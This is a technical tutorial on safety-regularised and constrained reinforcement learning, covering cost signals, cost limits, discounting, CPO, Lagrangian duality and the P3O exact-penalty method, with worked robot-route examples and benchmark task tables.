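# Safety-Regularised Policy Optimisation: Training Policies to Avoid Dangerous States

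## Rewards, costs and time spent in dangerous states

Safety-regularised policy optimisation is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. The designer supplies a reward for doing the task and a cost for being in a dangerous state. Training raises the reward while penalising time spent in dangerous states. For example, a small wheeled robot might have to drive across a floor to a target without coming too close to any obstacle. It earns reward as it nears the target and incurs a cost of 1 for every time step inside a safety margin around an obstacle. If trained on reward alone, the robot learns to cut through the margin whenever that is the shortest way, but it learns to go round if the penalty on the cost is strong enough.

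Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) train simulated robots on tasks like this one in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*. They call their training method safety-regularized optimization (SRO). Other methods in the family use different penalties, but nearly all are described using the terms of ordinary reinforcement learning and the same formal statement of the problem.

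### Policies, critics and small steps

At each time step the robot is in a state (its position and speed, say, with the distances to nearby obstacles) and takes an action, here a command to its motors. The policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In the work discussed here it is a neural network, and training means adjusting the network's parameters θ. After each action the robot lands in a new state and receives a reward r. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, one run of the task from start to finish. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, usually shrinks the later rewards:

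J_R(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The E stands for an average over many episodes, since the policy and the environment may both be random. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

A second network, the critic, estimates V(s), the average return that the policy will collect from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the first action is a. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better action a is than the policy's average action in that state. A single step gives a rough estimate of the advantage, r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. Suppose the critic's value for the robot's state was 5, and the robot then earned a reward of 1 and landed in a state with value 6. With γ = 0.9, the estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4, so the action turned out better than average.

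To improve the policy, the algorithm runs it for a batch of steps, estimates the advantage Â of each action taken, and moves θ in the direction

ĝ = average over the batch of ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) · Â

The first factor is the change in parameters that makes action a more probable in state s. Multiplying it by Â makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. This is the policy gradient. A cost penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward, replaces Â with the reward advantage minus the same multiple of the cost advantage.

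The estimate is reliable only near the current policy, because the batch records the states that the current policy visited. After a large change the robot ends up in other states, where the numbers may be badly wrong. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, a method known as TRPO, therefore put a limit on each step:

maximise E[ (π_θ(a | s) / π_old(a | s)) · Â ] subject to E[ KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) ] ≤ δ

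KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and δ is a small number the designer picks. In the theory behind TRPO, a penalty on the divergence guaranteed that the return would never fall. That penalty was so heavy that the steps became tiny, so TRPO uses the limit above instead and gives up the strict guarantee.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets a similar effect with less machinery. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, drop the constraint and clip the probability ratio instead:

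maximise E[ min( ratio · Â, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â ) ]

With ε = 0.2, the objective stops rewarding an increase in a good action's probability once the ratio reaches 1.2. Scores on seven simulated robot tasks were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no limit on the step, the average was −0.39, worse than random, because training on one task went so badly.

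### The constrained problem

The usual way to bring danger into this setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), whose theory Eitan Altman developed in the 1990s. A Markov decision process is what the robot already has: states, actions, rewards, and a rule of chance under which the next state depends only on the present state and action. A CMDP adds a cost c for each step and a cost limit d. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem in the standard form:

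maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

A policy that stays within the limit is called feasible. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. A walking robot, for example, might have one cost for excessive motor torque and another for falling. Every quantity defined for reward has a counterpart for cost, written V_C, Q_C and A_C. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), for instance, trains a cost critic alongside the reward critic and uses it to compute cost advantages in the same way as reward advantages.

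Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, favour limiting the cost over treating it as a second thing to minimise, because safety requirements tend to saturate. Once a system meets its requirement, lowering the cost further makes it no safer in any sense the designer cares about, and may well make it worse at its job. They also want to keep instructions about the task separate from instructions about danger, partly because the instructions about danger should carry over between tasks, as with a cost for striking a person, which makes sense whatever the robot is building.

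The limit applies only to the average cost, so a policy can satisfy the CMDP and still often enter the dangerous states the designer wanted it to avoid. Suppose the limit is 1 and the wheeled robot can take a short route, with a return of 10 and a cost of 2, or a long route, with a return of 6 and no cost. The best feasible policy chooses between them at random with equal probability, for an average return of 8 and an average cost of exactly 1. It therefore drives through the danger in half of its episodes, on average. A designer who cares about individual episodes needs a stricter constraint.

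### From total cost to share of time

J_C is a discounted sum, which is awkward to interpret. It becomes clearer through the occupancy measure, the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state and action:

ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor in front makes all the shares add up to 1. The total cost is then an average over these shares:

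J_C(π) = (1 / (1 − γ)) · Σ ρ_π(s, a) · c(s, a)

If every dangerous step has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0, only dangerous steps contribute to the sum. (1 − γ)J_C then equals the discounted share of time that the policy spends in the dangerous region, so limiting J_C limits that share.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot is in danger only at steps 3 and 4, counting from 0. Then J_C = 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ = 0.729 + 0.656 = 1.385, and the share is 0.1 × 1.385 = 0.139, or about 14 per cent. If the two dangerous steps were steps 30 and 31 instead, the robot would spend just as long too close to an obstacle, but J_C would be 0.081 and the share under 1 per cent, because discounting gives later steps less weight.

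Discounting gives early steps more weight, but people who ask for a safe robot usually want a low cost rate, the plain average cost per step. Kwon and colleagues state their safety requirement as a cost rate and relate it to the discounted cost through the classical result that (1 − γ)V_C approaches the average cost per step as γ approaches 1. The discounted share is therefore a fair stand-in for the cost rate over a long run when γ is close to 1, but at γ = 0.9 it mostly describes the first couple of dozen steps. Benchmark results are often reported without addressing this difference. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a suite of simulated safety tasks, defines the constraint with discounting but scores each policy on its undiscounted cost per episode.

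The occupancy measure also makes it possible to solve some CMDPs exactly. Reward and cost are both linear in ρ, so a CMDP with few states and known dynamics becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve. The unknowns are the shares ρ(s, a). They must satisfy the cost limit, and the time spent in each state must equal the time that starts there plus the discounted time that flows in from other states. Altman's *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* extended this approach to countably infinite sets of states and established that an optimal policy can be found among stationary policies, which do not change over time.

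A robot with continuous sensor readings and unknown friction has no such list of states, so the field moved to policy gradients. Uchibe and Doya proposed a policy-search method for CMDPs in 2007. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first general algorithm that could train neural networks while keeping close to the limit at each update. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) supplied a common set of test tasks, and much of the work since 2023 has used its successor, Safety Gymnasium.

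### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

Safe reinforcement learning can mean either keeping violations few during training or producing a policy that is safe to use afterwards. The first aim originally motivated much of this work. Achiam and colleagues open with the example of an industrial arm learning to assemble a new product in a factory, where a bad experiment could injure someone nearby. OpenAI gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without experiencing them.

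The cost incurred during training can be very different from the final policy's cost. A learner may crash ten thousand times in training and produce a policy that never crashes, while a more cautious learner may crash rarely and still produce a policy that exceeds the cost limit. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend separately measuring the final policy's return, the final policy's cost, and the average cost over the whole of training. They call the last the cost rate. Other papers use that term for the average cost per step of a single policy, so cost rates from two papers may not be comparable.

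A penalty is poorly suited to the first aim. It depends on costs the robot has already incurred, so a policy that starts out random has to enter dangerous states before it can learn to avoid them. Preventing those early violations requires some prior knowledge, which can be built into, for example, a shield, a component that checks each action and replaces unsafe ones while the policy is running. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that such filters can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training while matching or exceeding the task performance of standard constrained methods.

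Penalties are mainly meant to make the final policy safe, rather than to prevent violations during training, because training takes place in simulation. A simulated collision hurts nobody and uses little computing time. Collisions even help training, since a cost critic can hardly learn to predict danger from episodes that contain none. These methods also need so much practice that a simulator is hard to avoid. Tomilin and colleagues train each policy for 500 million steps, which would take a physical robot making twenty decisions a second about 290 days of continuous driving. They then test the final policy over 128 new episodes, call it safe if its average cost per episode stays under 25, and report violations during training separately.

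Simulators for robots have become much faster (Tomilin and colleagues report training up to 200 times faster than on comparable older benchmarks), and some policies trained in them have transferred to physical machines. Ray and colleagues had expected the difficulty of simulating people and other very complex systems to push training into the real world, where every violation counts. Their worry still seems right for people, and where no adequate simulator exists, a good final policy does not excuse the harm done during training.

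### Constrained Policy Optimization: solving for a step within the limit

The main alternative to a penalty is to put the cost limit inside each update. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, takes the TRPO step and adds one more condition. From the current policy π_k it looks for the new policy π that solves

maximise E[ A_R(s, a) ]

subject to J_C(π_k) + (1 / (1 − γ)) · E[ A_C(s, a) ] ≤ d and average KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ

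The averages run over states that the old policy visited and actions that the new policy would take there. The left side of the cost condition is a forecast of the new policy's cost, equal to the present cost plus the change predicted from the cost advantages. For the robot from before, with γ = 0.9 and J_C = 1.385, a limit of 1.5 means the next step may raise the average cost advantage to at most 0.1 × (1.5 − 1.385) = 0.0115. If the limit were 1, the step would have to lower it to −0.0385 or less.

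Solving this exactly takes too much computation for a large network. CPO replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations and the KL term with a quadratic one, which leaves a small problem that can be solved quickly. It then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the conditions. If an earlier error has put the policy so far over the limit that no permitted step leads back, CPO ignores the reward for one update and takes the step that lowers the cost fastest. Solving the small problem also produces a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a penalty weight. CPO computes this multiplier afresh at every update, while the adaptive-penalty methods adjust theirs gradually from one update to the next.

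The forecast relies on the old policy's states, so it can be wrong. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how wrong. If π_{k+1} solves the problem above, then

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Here ε_C is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. The new policy can exceed the limit, but the maximum overshoot shrinks as the permitted step size δ shrinks. The maximum grows with ε_C and with the square of the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

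That square makes the bound much looser as γ approaches 1. With δ = 0.01, ε_C = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the possible overshoot is about 1.3, compared with a J_C of 10 for a robot in constant danger. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the possible overshoot to 140, which is more than the J_C of 100 for constant danger, so the bound rules out nothing. The guarantee is useful for short horizons or very small steps, but for long tasks the case for CPO has to come from experiments.

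In the first experiments, Achiam and colleagues used constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to train a point robot, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. They also trained the first two to gather apples without touching bombs. CPO brought the cost close to the limit in every case, and tracked it almost exactly in the simpler tasks. An adaptive penalty method, with the same kind of limit on the size of each policy update, usually ended with a policy within the cost limit but exceeded the limit during training. Some of CPO's accuracy came from an extra margin that the researchers added in most of the tasks. They added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, which made up for nearly all of the approximation error.

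CPO did less well on harder tasks. When Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, ran it on Safety Gym two years later, they were surprised that it performed poorly compared with simple adaptive penalties. Later work tried to fix CPO's update. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) first takes a step for reward and then projects the policy back onto the constraint, which avoids the updates for which CPO's problem has no solution. Both methods still need a lot of computation with the matrix that describes the KL term. Belouadah and colleagues say that much of the field went back to subtracting the cost from the reward because of this computation and the Safety Gym results.

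## Choosing the cost signal and the limit

A training algorithm takes the cost and the cost limit as given. If the designer marks the wrong steps as dangerous, or sets a limit that an unsafe policy already meets, changing the penalty will not fix the mistake. Safety Gym supplies a cost for each step but no limit, because Ray and colleagues think the system's designer should choose it. They prefer a limit to a penalty weight partly because a designer can say what a limit means before training. A designer can find the penalty weight that satisfies a safety requirement only by running the training.

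### The tasks in Safety Gymnasium

The standard test tasks illustrate these choices. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps Goal, Button and Push from Safety Gym and adds several more, including Circle and Velocity.

| Task | What earns reward | What costs 1 per step | Cost per episode when training ignores cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching a series of goal positions | Being inside a hazard, a flat circle on the floor | 48 |
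| Button | Pressing whichever button is lit | Being inside a hazard, touching a moving obstacle, pressing a wrong button | 151 |
| Push | Pushing a box to a series of goals | Being inside a hazard | 58 |
| Circle | Moving fast along a circle | Being beyond either of two walls that cut across the circle | 203 |
| Velocity | Running forwards as fast as possible | Exceeding a speed limit | 944 |

The last column comes from policies that Ji and colleagues trained with ordinary PPO on the reward alone. The first four figures are for a simple robot that can only turn and drive forwards or backwards, on the easier of the two levels that have costs. The fifth is for the four-legged ant. In Goal, Button and Push, the simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route and has to recognise hazards from its sensors.

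### Binary and graded costs

All the costs in the table are binary: a step costs 1 if the robot did something unsafe in it and 0 otherwise. A graded cost also depends on how unsafe the step was. CRAX, the benchmark of Tomilin and colleagues, offers both kinds for speed. If v is the robot's speed, τ the speed limit and w a scale that the designer picks, the two are

binary: c = w if v > τ, otherwise 0

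graded: c = w · max(0, v − τ)

For a round hazard of radius r, CRAX makes the cost proportional to max(0, 1 − x/r), where x is the robot's distance from the centre. The cost is 0 at the edge and rises steadily towards the centre.

A binary cost is easy to interpret because its total is the number of time steps spent in danger. Its drawback is that every violation incurs the same cost. With a speed limit of 2.6 metres per second, a robot that cannot get under the limit has no reason to slow down from 6 metres per second to 3. A binary cost can even encourage speed. A robot that crosses a hazard one metre wide incurs a cost of 20 at 5 centimetres per step, but only 10 at 10 centimetres per step. If the hazard represents an area where people walk, crossing it faster is the wrong behaviour to learn.

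The cost critic makes up for some of this. A robot in the middle of a hazard needs more steps to get out than a robot near the edge, so its predicted cost is higher even though the cost per step is the same. But the critic can only recover differences in how long the robot takes to get out. If the middle of the hazard is more dangerous for some other reason, the designer has to include that in the cost.

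A graded cost falls with partial improvement, such as when the robot slows from 6 to 4 metres per second, but small violations add little to it. With w = 1 and a limit of 25 per episode, an ant that runs 0.02 metres per second too fast in every one of 1,000 steps has a total cost of 20 and counts as safe, whereas its binary cost would be 1,000. This may be acceptable if the speed limit was a cautious guess, but not if the threshold is the edge of a drop.

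A graded cost also changes what the limit means. If the maximum cost is 1 per step, a robot that stays inside the edge of a hazard by a tenth of the radius incurs a cost of 0.1 per step, and can stay there for 250 steps before it reaches a limit of 25. CRAX uses that limit for all eight of its tasks. In one, a humanoid has to move forwards under an imaginary ceiling, and the cost grows as the humanoid rises above 1.3 metres. In another, a two-legged walker has to step around hazards, and the cost grows with the square of how far a foot lands inside one. On the easiest level of both tasks, PPO stayed under 25 even though it ignores the cost, so the limit had no effect on which policies counted as safe.

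A reasonable compromise is to train on a graded cost and count dangerous steps separately, so that the designer can still see how much time the robot spends in danger.

If there is more than one kind of danger, the designer must also decide how to combine their costs. Safety Gym can either add up the separate costs or give a single cost of 1 if anything went wrong. Ray and colleagues used the second option in their experiments, with one limit for everything. Under a single limit, a policy can have more collisions if it presses fewer wrong buttons, which separate limits would prevent.

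The problem is harder outside robotics, where the breaches come in different units. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) contains nine industrial planning tasks with costs. In its power-station task, the cost covers switching a generator on or off too soon, changing its output too fast and overloading a transmission line. Whoever sets the scales for these terms decides how much overloading is as bad as one early shutdown.

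### Where the limit of 25 comes from

If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each dangerous step costs 1, a limit of 25 lets the robot spend an average of 2.5 per cent of its time in danger. Ji and colleagues use 25 for every algorithm they test. *ROSARL* (2023) also uses 25, citing Ray and colleagues' choice of that limit. *Safe CoR* (2024) uses limits of 0.025 for Goal and 0.02 for Button, which appear to be similar allowances expressed as a cost per step.

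A shared limit makes results easier to compare, but it is a benchmarking convention and can be looser than a task requires. At 2.5 per cent, a warehouse robot could spend twelve minutes of an eight-hour shift too close to people. *ROSARL* trains the standard methods with a limit of 25, then counts any run that touches a hazard as a failure.

A limit of 25 is also stricter in some tasks than in others. To meet it on Goal, a policy that ignores cost has to cut its time in danger roughly in half. The ant in the Velocity task has to cut its time over the speed limit by 97 per cent. Spoor and colleagues complain that researchers often set the limit arbitrarily, without checking how restrictive it is, and suggest testing each task at two or more limits. They chose one limit from the range where tightening it sharply reduces the return and another from the range where tightening it has less effect.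 They recommend limits of 15 and 40 for Goal, 50 and 150 for Button, 10 and 50 for Push, 20 and 150 for Circle, and 5 and 400 for the ant's Velocity task.

The thresholds inside the cost also warrant scrutiny. CRAX sets its speed limits at 100, 75 and 50 per cent of the speed that an unconstrained robot of the same type reaches. For the ant, these limits are 2.62, 1.97 and 1.31 metres per second. This is a sensible way to make a benchmark progressively harder, but the limits are not based on the speed at which a real machine would hurt someone.

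A designer who has a real requirement may want to train with a limit stricter than that requirement. In one of Spoor and colleagues' tests on Button, ten training runs with a limit of 25 ended with an average cost of 24.85 and a standard deviation of 8.39. The average is within the limit, but with that much spread some of the policies almost certainly exceeded it, and only one policy would go into the robot. Spoor and colleagues raise the idea of a stricter training limit but don't test how large the margin should be.

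### Discounted, total and average cost

With a discount factor of 0.99, a hazard 300 steps ahead has about 5 per cent of the weight of an immediate one (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). In an episode of 1,000 steps, 25 dangerous steps with a cost of 1 each have a discounted cost of 22.2 if they come first, about 2.5 if they are evenly spaced and about 0.001 if they come last. The undiscounted total is 25 and the average cost per step is 0.025 in all three cases.

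A limit of 25 is far too loose for the discounted cost. A robot in danger at every step has a discounted cost of only 100, so this limit would let it spend a quarter of its time in danger, ten times the intended share.

Like Tomilin and colleagues, Ji and colleagues define the constraint on discounted cost but score policies on the undiscounted total. Their figure of 944 for the ant must be undiscounted, since a discounted cost could not exceed 100 at their γ of 0.99. The limit of 400 that Spoor and colleagues recommend must be undiscounted for the same reason.

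Even when the limit applies to the total cost, discounting still affects learning through the cost critic. Suppose a robot turns into a corridor and meets an unavoidable hazard 300 steps later. Only 5 per cent of the hazard's cost counts against the turn, so training does little to steer the robot away from the corridor. The duration of 300 steps depends on the simulator, and in CRAX it is 2.4 seconds for the point robot and 15 seconds for the ant. Increasing the cost critic's discount factor to 0.999 would raise the share of the cost that counts to 74 per cent, but predictions that far ahead are noisier and harder to learn.

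Limits on total and average cost are equivalent when all episodes have the same length, but many walking robots end an episode early by falling over. A humanoid that exceeds the speed limit for 20 steps and falls at step 100 has a total cost of 20, which is within a limit of 25, even though it was speeding for a fifth of the episode. A robot can therefore meet a limit on total cost by falling over early. Tomilin and colleagues reduce this incentive by adding a cost for falling in their walking task with hazards on the path. A limit on average cost has the opposite weakness, because a robot can lower its average by standing still after a dangerous stretch.

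### Kinds of constraint

All three measures describe an average over episodes. Other constraints ask for more. In the table, Σc is the total cost of an episode.

| Constraint | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σc] ≤ d | The average over episodes is within the limit |
| Per-state | E[c(s, a)] ≤ d for every state s | In no state are the policy's actions too costly on average |
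| Probability of violation | P(Σc ≥ C) ≤ p | At most a share p of episodes reach a cost of C |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | average of Σc over the worst share α of episodes ≤ d | Even the bad episodes are within the limit on average |
| Almost-sure | P(Σc ≤ d) = 1 | Every episode is within the limit, apart from events of probability zero |

A policy with no cost in 95 per cent of its episodes and a cost of 400 in the rest has an expected cost of 20, so it satisfies a limit of 25. It also satisfies a rule that at most 10 per cent of episodes may reach a cost of 25. But its CVaR over the worst 5 per cent of episodes is 400, and it fails the almost-sure constraint. Nearly all benchmark results use the first constraint in the table, which suits harms that add up, such as wear on a motor. Harms where even one bad episode is unacceptable need other training methods.

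### What the cost leaves out

If something dangerous carries no cost, training gives the policy no reason to avoid it. The robot can hit the fragile vase in the easier level of Goal, or the pillar in the easier level of Push, without incurring a cost. In the Push task in CRAX, the robot incurs a cost for entering a hazard but not for pushing the block through one. These omissions were deliberate, to keep the tasks simple. In a real warehouse, the same omission could lead a robot to push a parcel through a chemical spill that it avoids entering itself.

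It is sometimes unclear whether a harm belongs in the cost signal. In one of Ramanujam and colleagues' power tasks, leaving customers without electricity lowers the reward, as does the fuel bill. In another, which involves planning new power stations, it counts as a safety cost. Both choices are defensible, but in the first task a policy can cut people off and stay within its cost limit if it saves enough elsewhere.

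A cost can also come too late to be much use. In the inventory task from the same suite, an order takes time to move through the supply chain, and an overfull warehouse incurs a cost only once the order arrives. The policy has to connect that cost with a decision it made many steps earlier. A moving robot has a similar problem because it can't stop instantly. At 2 metres per second, a robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs a full metre to stop. If the cost begins at the surface of the obstacle, it is still zero when the robot passes the last point where it could have avoided the collision. With a safety margin wider than the braking distance, the cost begins while the robot can still stop in time.

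A policy can also lower some costs without becoming any safer. Several of the industrial simulators automatically correct impossible actions, for instance by reducing a batch that needs more raw material than there is in stock. If these corrections carried no cost, a policy could keep proposing impossible batches and leave the simulator to fix them, but a real plant would not fix them. Ramanujam and colleagues therefore assign a cost to the difference between the proposed action and the corrected one. The Circle task avoids a similar loophole by assigning a cost of 1 to every step beyond the walls. If only crossing had a cost, the robot could cross once and stay outside without further cost.

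Critics of constrained reinforcement learning generalise from such cases. They argue that people write reward functions that look right but produce bad behaviour, and will make the same mistakes with cost functions, so constraints only move the problem. Ray and colleagues answer that designers need not write the cost by hand, because the techniques for learning a reward function from human judgements also work for costs. They conjecture that a separate list of things to avoid will be easier to learn than one reward that covers everything.

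Later work supports the first part of that answer. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) developed TraCeS, which learns a safety signal from labels without needing a known cost function or limit. In simulated control tasks, it satisfied the constraints better than the methods they compared it with and made better use of the labels. Their tests included long tasks and noisy or inconsistent labels.

Learning a cost from labels still requires judgement. Labellers can only mark dangers they notice, and the learned cost may be badly wrong in situations unlike any of the labelled examples. Training makes this worse, because optimising for reward tends to push the policy towards states where the learned cost is mistakenly low. Labellers also set a limit implicitly when they mark one near miss as safe and a slightly nearer one as unsafe. Learned costs seem most useful for harms that people recognise easily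 but struggle to define. For a speed limit or a maximum load, a formula is simpler and much easier to check.

### Questions to settle before training

- Does every harm that matters carry a cost? One way to find out is to train a policy briefly, watch recordings of its zero-cost episodes and look for anything that a person on the site would object to.
- What does a policy that ignores cost score? If it is already under the limit, either the limit or the scale of the cost needs to change.
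- Can the designer state the limit in ordinary units, such as minutes per shift or collisions per year, and would the people at risk accept it?
- How long before an accident does the robot have to act to prevent it? The cost has to start early enough, and the discount factor has to be high enough, to cover that interval.
- Could the robot lower its cost by falling over, standing still, rushing through a hazard or leaving the simulator to correct it?
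- Is a good average enough, or does every single episode have to stay within the limit?

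## Penalties whose strength is set in advance

The simplest way to use a cost signal is to pick a number β before training and subtract β times the cost from the reward at every step. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO then maximises

J_R(π) − β · J_C(π)

and needs no other change. The hard part is choosing β. Suppose the wheeled robot has four possible routes across the floor, and the designer will accept an expected cost of at most 10 per trip.

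| Route | Return | Cost | Score at β = 0.05 | Score at β = 0.2 | Score at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, straight through the hazards | 20 | 60 | 17 | 8 | −10 |
| B, across one hazard | 17 | 20 | 16 | 13 | 7 |
| C, all the way round | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| D, along the edge of a hazard | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | 10 | 7 |

A and B tie when 20 − 60β = 17 − 20β, which gives β = 0.075. B and C tie when 17 − 20β = 10, which gives β = 0.35. So A scores highest when β is below 0.075, B when it is between 0.075 and 0.35, and C when it is above 0.35.

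Route D does not score highest at any value of β, because it beats C only when β is below 0.2 and beats B only when β is above 0.5. Yet if the robot has to commit to a single route, D is the best one that meets the limit. Setting β to 0.34 gives a cost of 20 and setting it to 0.36 gives a cost of 0, but no value between them gives a cost of 10.

### The frontier and its slope

The robot can do better than D by choosing between B and C at random. With equal probabilities, its average return is 13.5 and its average cost is 10. Other probabilities give other points on the straight line between B and C. The return-cost frontier, which is the highest return achievable at each level of cost, therefore consists of two straight lines, from C to B and from B to A. D's return is 1.5 lower than the frontier at the same cost.

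Between C and B, each extra unit of cost adds 7/20 = 0.35 of return. Between B and A, it adds only 3/40 = 0.075. These slopes are the same two penalty weights at which the winning route changed. With a penalty weight of β, moving further along the frontier is worthwhile as long as one more unit of cost adds more than β of return. The right weight for a given limit is thus the slope of the frontier at that limit. Here it is 0.35 for any limit between 0 and 20, 0.075 between 20 and 60, and zero above 60, where even route A is acceptable.

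Nobody knows this slope before training, and it also depends on the units of the reward. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, the right weight rises from 0.35 to 3.5, even though the robot, the floor and the limit stay the same.

Where the frontier curves, each weight corresponds to one point, so a designer can get close to the limit by trying different weights. A robot that can pass an obstacle at any distance probably has a curved frontier. Choices between distinct alternatives, such as going left or right round a building, tend to produce straight stretches, where a fixed weight fails as it did with the four routes.

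### What duality promises

The formal version of this argument uses the Lagrangian, which is the penalised objective with a constant added:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

Let g(λ) be the highest value of L over all policies. For any λ ≥ 0, g(λ) is at least as high as the best return within the limit, because a feasible policy has J_C − d ≤ 0 and so the second term never lowers its score. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises this upper bound. With the four routes and a limit of 10, g(0) = 20, g(0.075) = 16.25, g(0.35) = 13.5 and g(0.5) = 15. The lowest value is 13.5, which equals the return of the even mixture of B and C. If the robot could not randomise, the best feasible return would be D's 12, leaving a duality gap of 1.5.

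Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero for constrained decision problems in general if rewards and costs are bounded, at least one policy stays strictly inside the limit, and the policy can be chosen from all randomised policies. The result is surprising because return is not a concave function of the policy, and non-concave problems often have a duality gap.

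The proof relies on the occupancy measure. If two policies have occupancy measures ρ₁ and ρ₂, then for any μ between 0 and 1, some third policy has the measure μρ₁ + (1 − μ)ρ₂. In each state, this policy takes each action with probability equal to that action's share of the mixed measure in that state, so it doesn't require a random choice between the first two policies at the start of the episode. Return and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, so the third policy's return and cost lie on the straight line between those of the first two. The frontier therefore never falls below a line joining two of its points, so every point on it has a slope that can serve as a weight.

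A neural network can only approximate such a policy. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network's action probabilities are within ε of the target in every state, the occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1, while the largest possible difference is 2. A more accurate network can make the loss from approximation arbitrarily small, but long tasks require very high accuracy.

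By the theorem, there is a weight λ* at which the best penalised score, plus the constant, equals the best return within the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a paper on the limits of learning from weighted rewards, notes that the constrained problem therefore seems no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from finding λ*.

In the four-route example, however, λ* is 0.35, and at that weight B, C and every mixture of them tie with a penalised score of 10. A training run with exactly the right weight may therefore end at any cost from 0 to 20. By the theorem, the two problems have the same best value, but a policy that solves the penalised one may not be feasible. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy for each weight, which policy gradients do not guarantee. One response is to keep adjusting the weight during training. Another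 is to reshape the penalty so that the score has a single peak at or just below the limit.

### Penalising only the excess

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take the second course. Their method, P3O, penalises only the part of the cost that exceeds the limit:

maximise J_R(π) − κ · max(0, J_C(π) − d)

Suppose that the robot may mix routes and that κ = 0.2. The even mixture of B and C is within the limit and scores 13.5. B exceeds the limit by 10 and scores 17 − 0.2 × 10 = 15, so training settles on B, at twice the permitted cost. With κ = 0.5, B scores only 12, so training settles on the mixture, which has a cost of exactly 10. An ordinary penalty with β = 0.5 would have led to C, with a return of 10. Setting β too high therefore lowers the robot's return by 3.5, whereas setting κ too high does not, in theory,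 lower it at all.

Mathematicians call this an exact penalty because a finite κ is enough to reproduce the constrained solution. Zhang and colleagues prove that κ must be at least the Lagrange multiplier at the constrained optimum, or the largest multiplier if there are several constraints. Here the multiplier is 0.35. A slightly larger κ is safer, since at exactly 0.35 every mixture with a cost between 10 and 20 has the same score. A squared penalty, κ · max(0, J_C − d)², is not exact because its slope is zero at the limit, so a small violation always improves the score. With this penalty, the robot would stop at a cost of 10.35 for κ = 0.5 and 10.035 for κ = 5.

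In training, P3O estimates the excess with the same kind of forecast as CPO. It then clips the probability ratios for cost as PPO does for reward, but takes the larger of the clipped and unclipped values because cost is to be reduced. For example, if an action has a cost advantage of 2 and its probability has fallen to half its old value, the unclipped term is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the clipped term is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. P3O uses 1.6, so making the action even rarer in this update does not improve the objective further. Standard gradient descent can minimise the resulting single loss without CPO's heavy matrix computations.

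A large κ magnifies errors in practice, although in theory κ has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error from forecasting with the old policy's states is proportional to κ · m · √δ, where m is the number of constraints and δ is the divergence between the old and new policies. To double κ without loosening this bound, the designer has to cut δ to a quarter of its value.

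A large κ also makes the behaviour around the limit abrupt. The four-route objective rises by 0.35 per unit of cost just below a cost of 10. Just above 10, it falls by 0.15 per unit if κ = 0.5, but by 19.65 if κ = 20. With κ = 20, a small overestimate of the cost due to sampling error can trigger a large step back.

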